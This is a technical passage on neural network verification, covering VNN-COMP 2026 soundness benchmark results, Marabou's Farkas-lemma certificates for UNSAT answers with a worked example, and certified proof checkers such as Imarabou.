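VNN-COMP 2026 included a version of SoundnessBench with 60 queries on two networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 59 of them, 45 by finding a counterexample, so the best tools can now find many of the planted counterexamples. It also gave one incorrect result, and the penalty put it behind Vibecheck, which solved 53 without an error. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results. The incorrect results may include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, because the organisers count both. The alpha-beta-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, so its result is not a fully independent test.

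Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks. Because the correct answers are known, it can expose both false "satisfiable" and false "unsatisfiable" results without relying on other tools. The organisers plan to explore using such known answers to decide which results are correct. A tool that passes these tests may still fail on a layer type or a combination of settings that they don't include.

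### Certificates for UNSAT answers

A certificate lets a separate program check an UNSAT answer without trusting the verifier. Marabou's certificates use a version of the Farkas lemma. By this lemma, if a set of linear equations has no solution within given limits on its variables, some weighted sum of the equations also has no solution within those limits. The weights form a proof vector, and checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

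A complete certificate is a tree with the same splits as the solver's search and a proof vector for each leaf. For the query y ≥ 2.75 in the running example, the solver can split on neuron 1 and then, if neuron 1 is active, on neuron 2. As in the preprocessor, s1 = a1 − z1 and s2 = a2 − z2. Each is 0 when its neuron is active.

| Part | Weighted sum of the equations | Limits used | Smallest possible left side |
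|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | y − a1 − a2 = 0 | y ≥ 2.75, a1 ≤ 0, a2 ≤ 2 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | y − x1 − x2 − s1 − a2 = 0 | y ≥ 2.75, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1, s1 ≤ 0, a2 ≤ 0 | 0.75 |
| Both active | y − 2·x1 − s1 − s2 = 0 | y ≥ 2.75, x1 ≤ 1, s1 ≤ 0, s2 ≤ 0 | 0.75 |

In each part the left side would have to be 0 but is at least 0.75, so no solution exists.

The first part uses the limit a2 ≤ 2, which does not follow from the linear equations alone. It needs a lemma, a step that derives one limit from another through the ReLU. *PICID* (2025) calls the starting limit the causing bound and the resulting limit the derived bound. Here the causing bound is z2 ≤ 2, which needs its own proof vector, based on z2 = x1 − x2 and the limits of the square. The false limit z1 ≤ 1.5 would fail at this step, because x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 prove only that z1 ≤ 2.

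The same proofs can help the search. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) attaches each proof vector to the neuron phases it assumes. If the vector is valid, the solver can store those phases as a reusable conflict.

Checking certificates is more practical than proving that the verifier has no bugs, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers close to infeasible for a mature tool. But the user then has to trust the checker. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Rounding errors are unlikely to matter when the contradiction is as large as 0.75, but they could when it is tiny.

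*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents Imarabou, which avoids this problem. Its developers proved the core of the checker correct using Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover with exact arithmetic. Whether they can prove the entire program correct is still an open question. Greater reliability usually makes a checker slower, so an earlier version, in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), offered several modes that balanced reliability and speed differently.

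Marabou's certificates cover only part of its work. According to Wu and colleagues, the proof module follows the SMT solver, adding a node to the tree at each split and a proof vector for each lemma and each UNSAT part. The preprocessor is a separate component that runs earlier, so the certificate appears to start from the preprocessed query and to leave out the merging and removal of variables. It also can't be used to detect errors in reading the network file, and it doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network.

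In 2024, proof production worked with only some of Marabou's features, and parallel solving was not among them. According to Isac's July 2026 tutorial, it still did not work with Split-and-Conquer. A user who needs certificates for a divided query could split it by hand, run Marabou with proof production on each part, and check separately that the parts cover the original region.

Other verifiers mostly return UNSAT without a certificate, and VNN-COMP 2026 did not require one, though its organisers name this as a longer-term goal. One obstacle is proof size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that a Marabou proof grows with the number of splits and that storing it may take a lot of memory even for small networks. Bound tightening that avoids splits therefore also shortens the certificate, as long as the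 verifier can prove the tighter bounds as lemmas.
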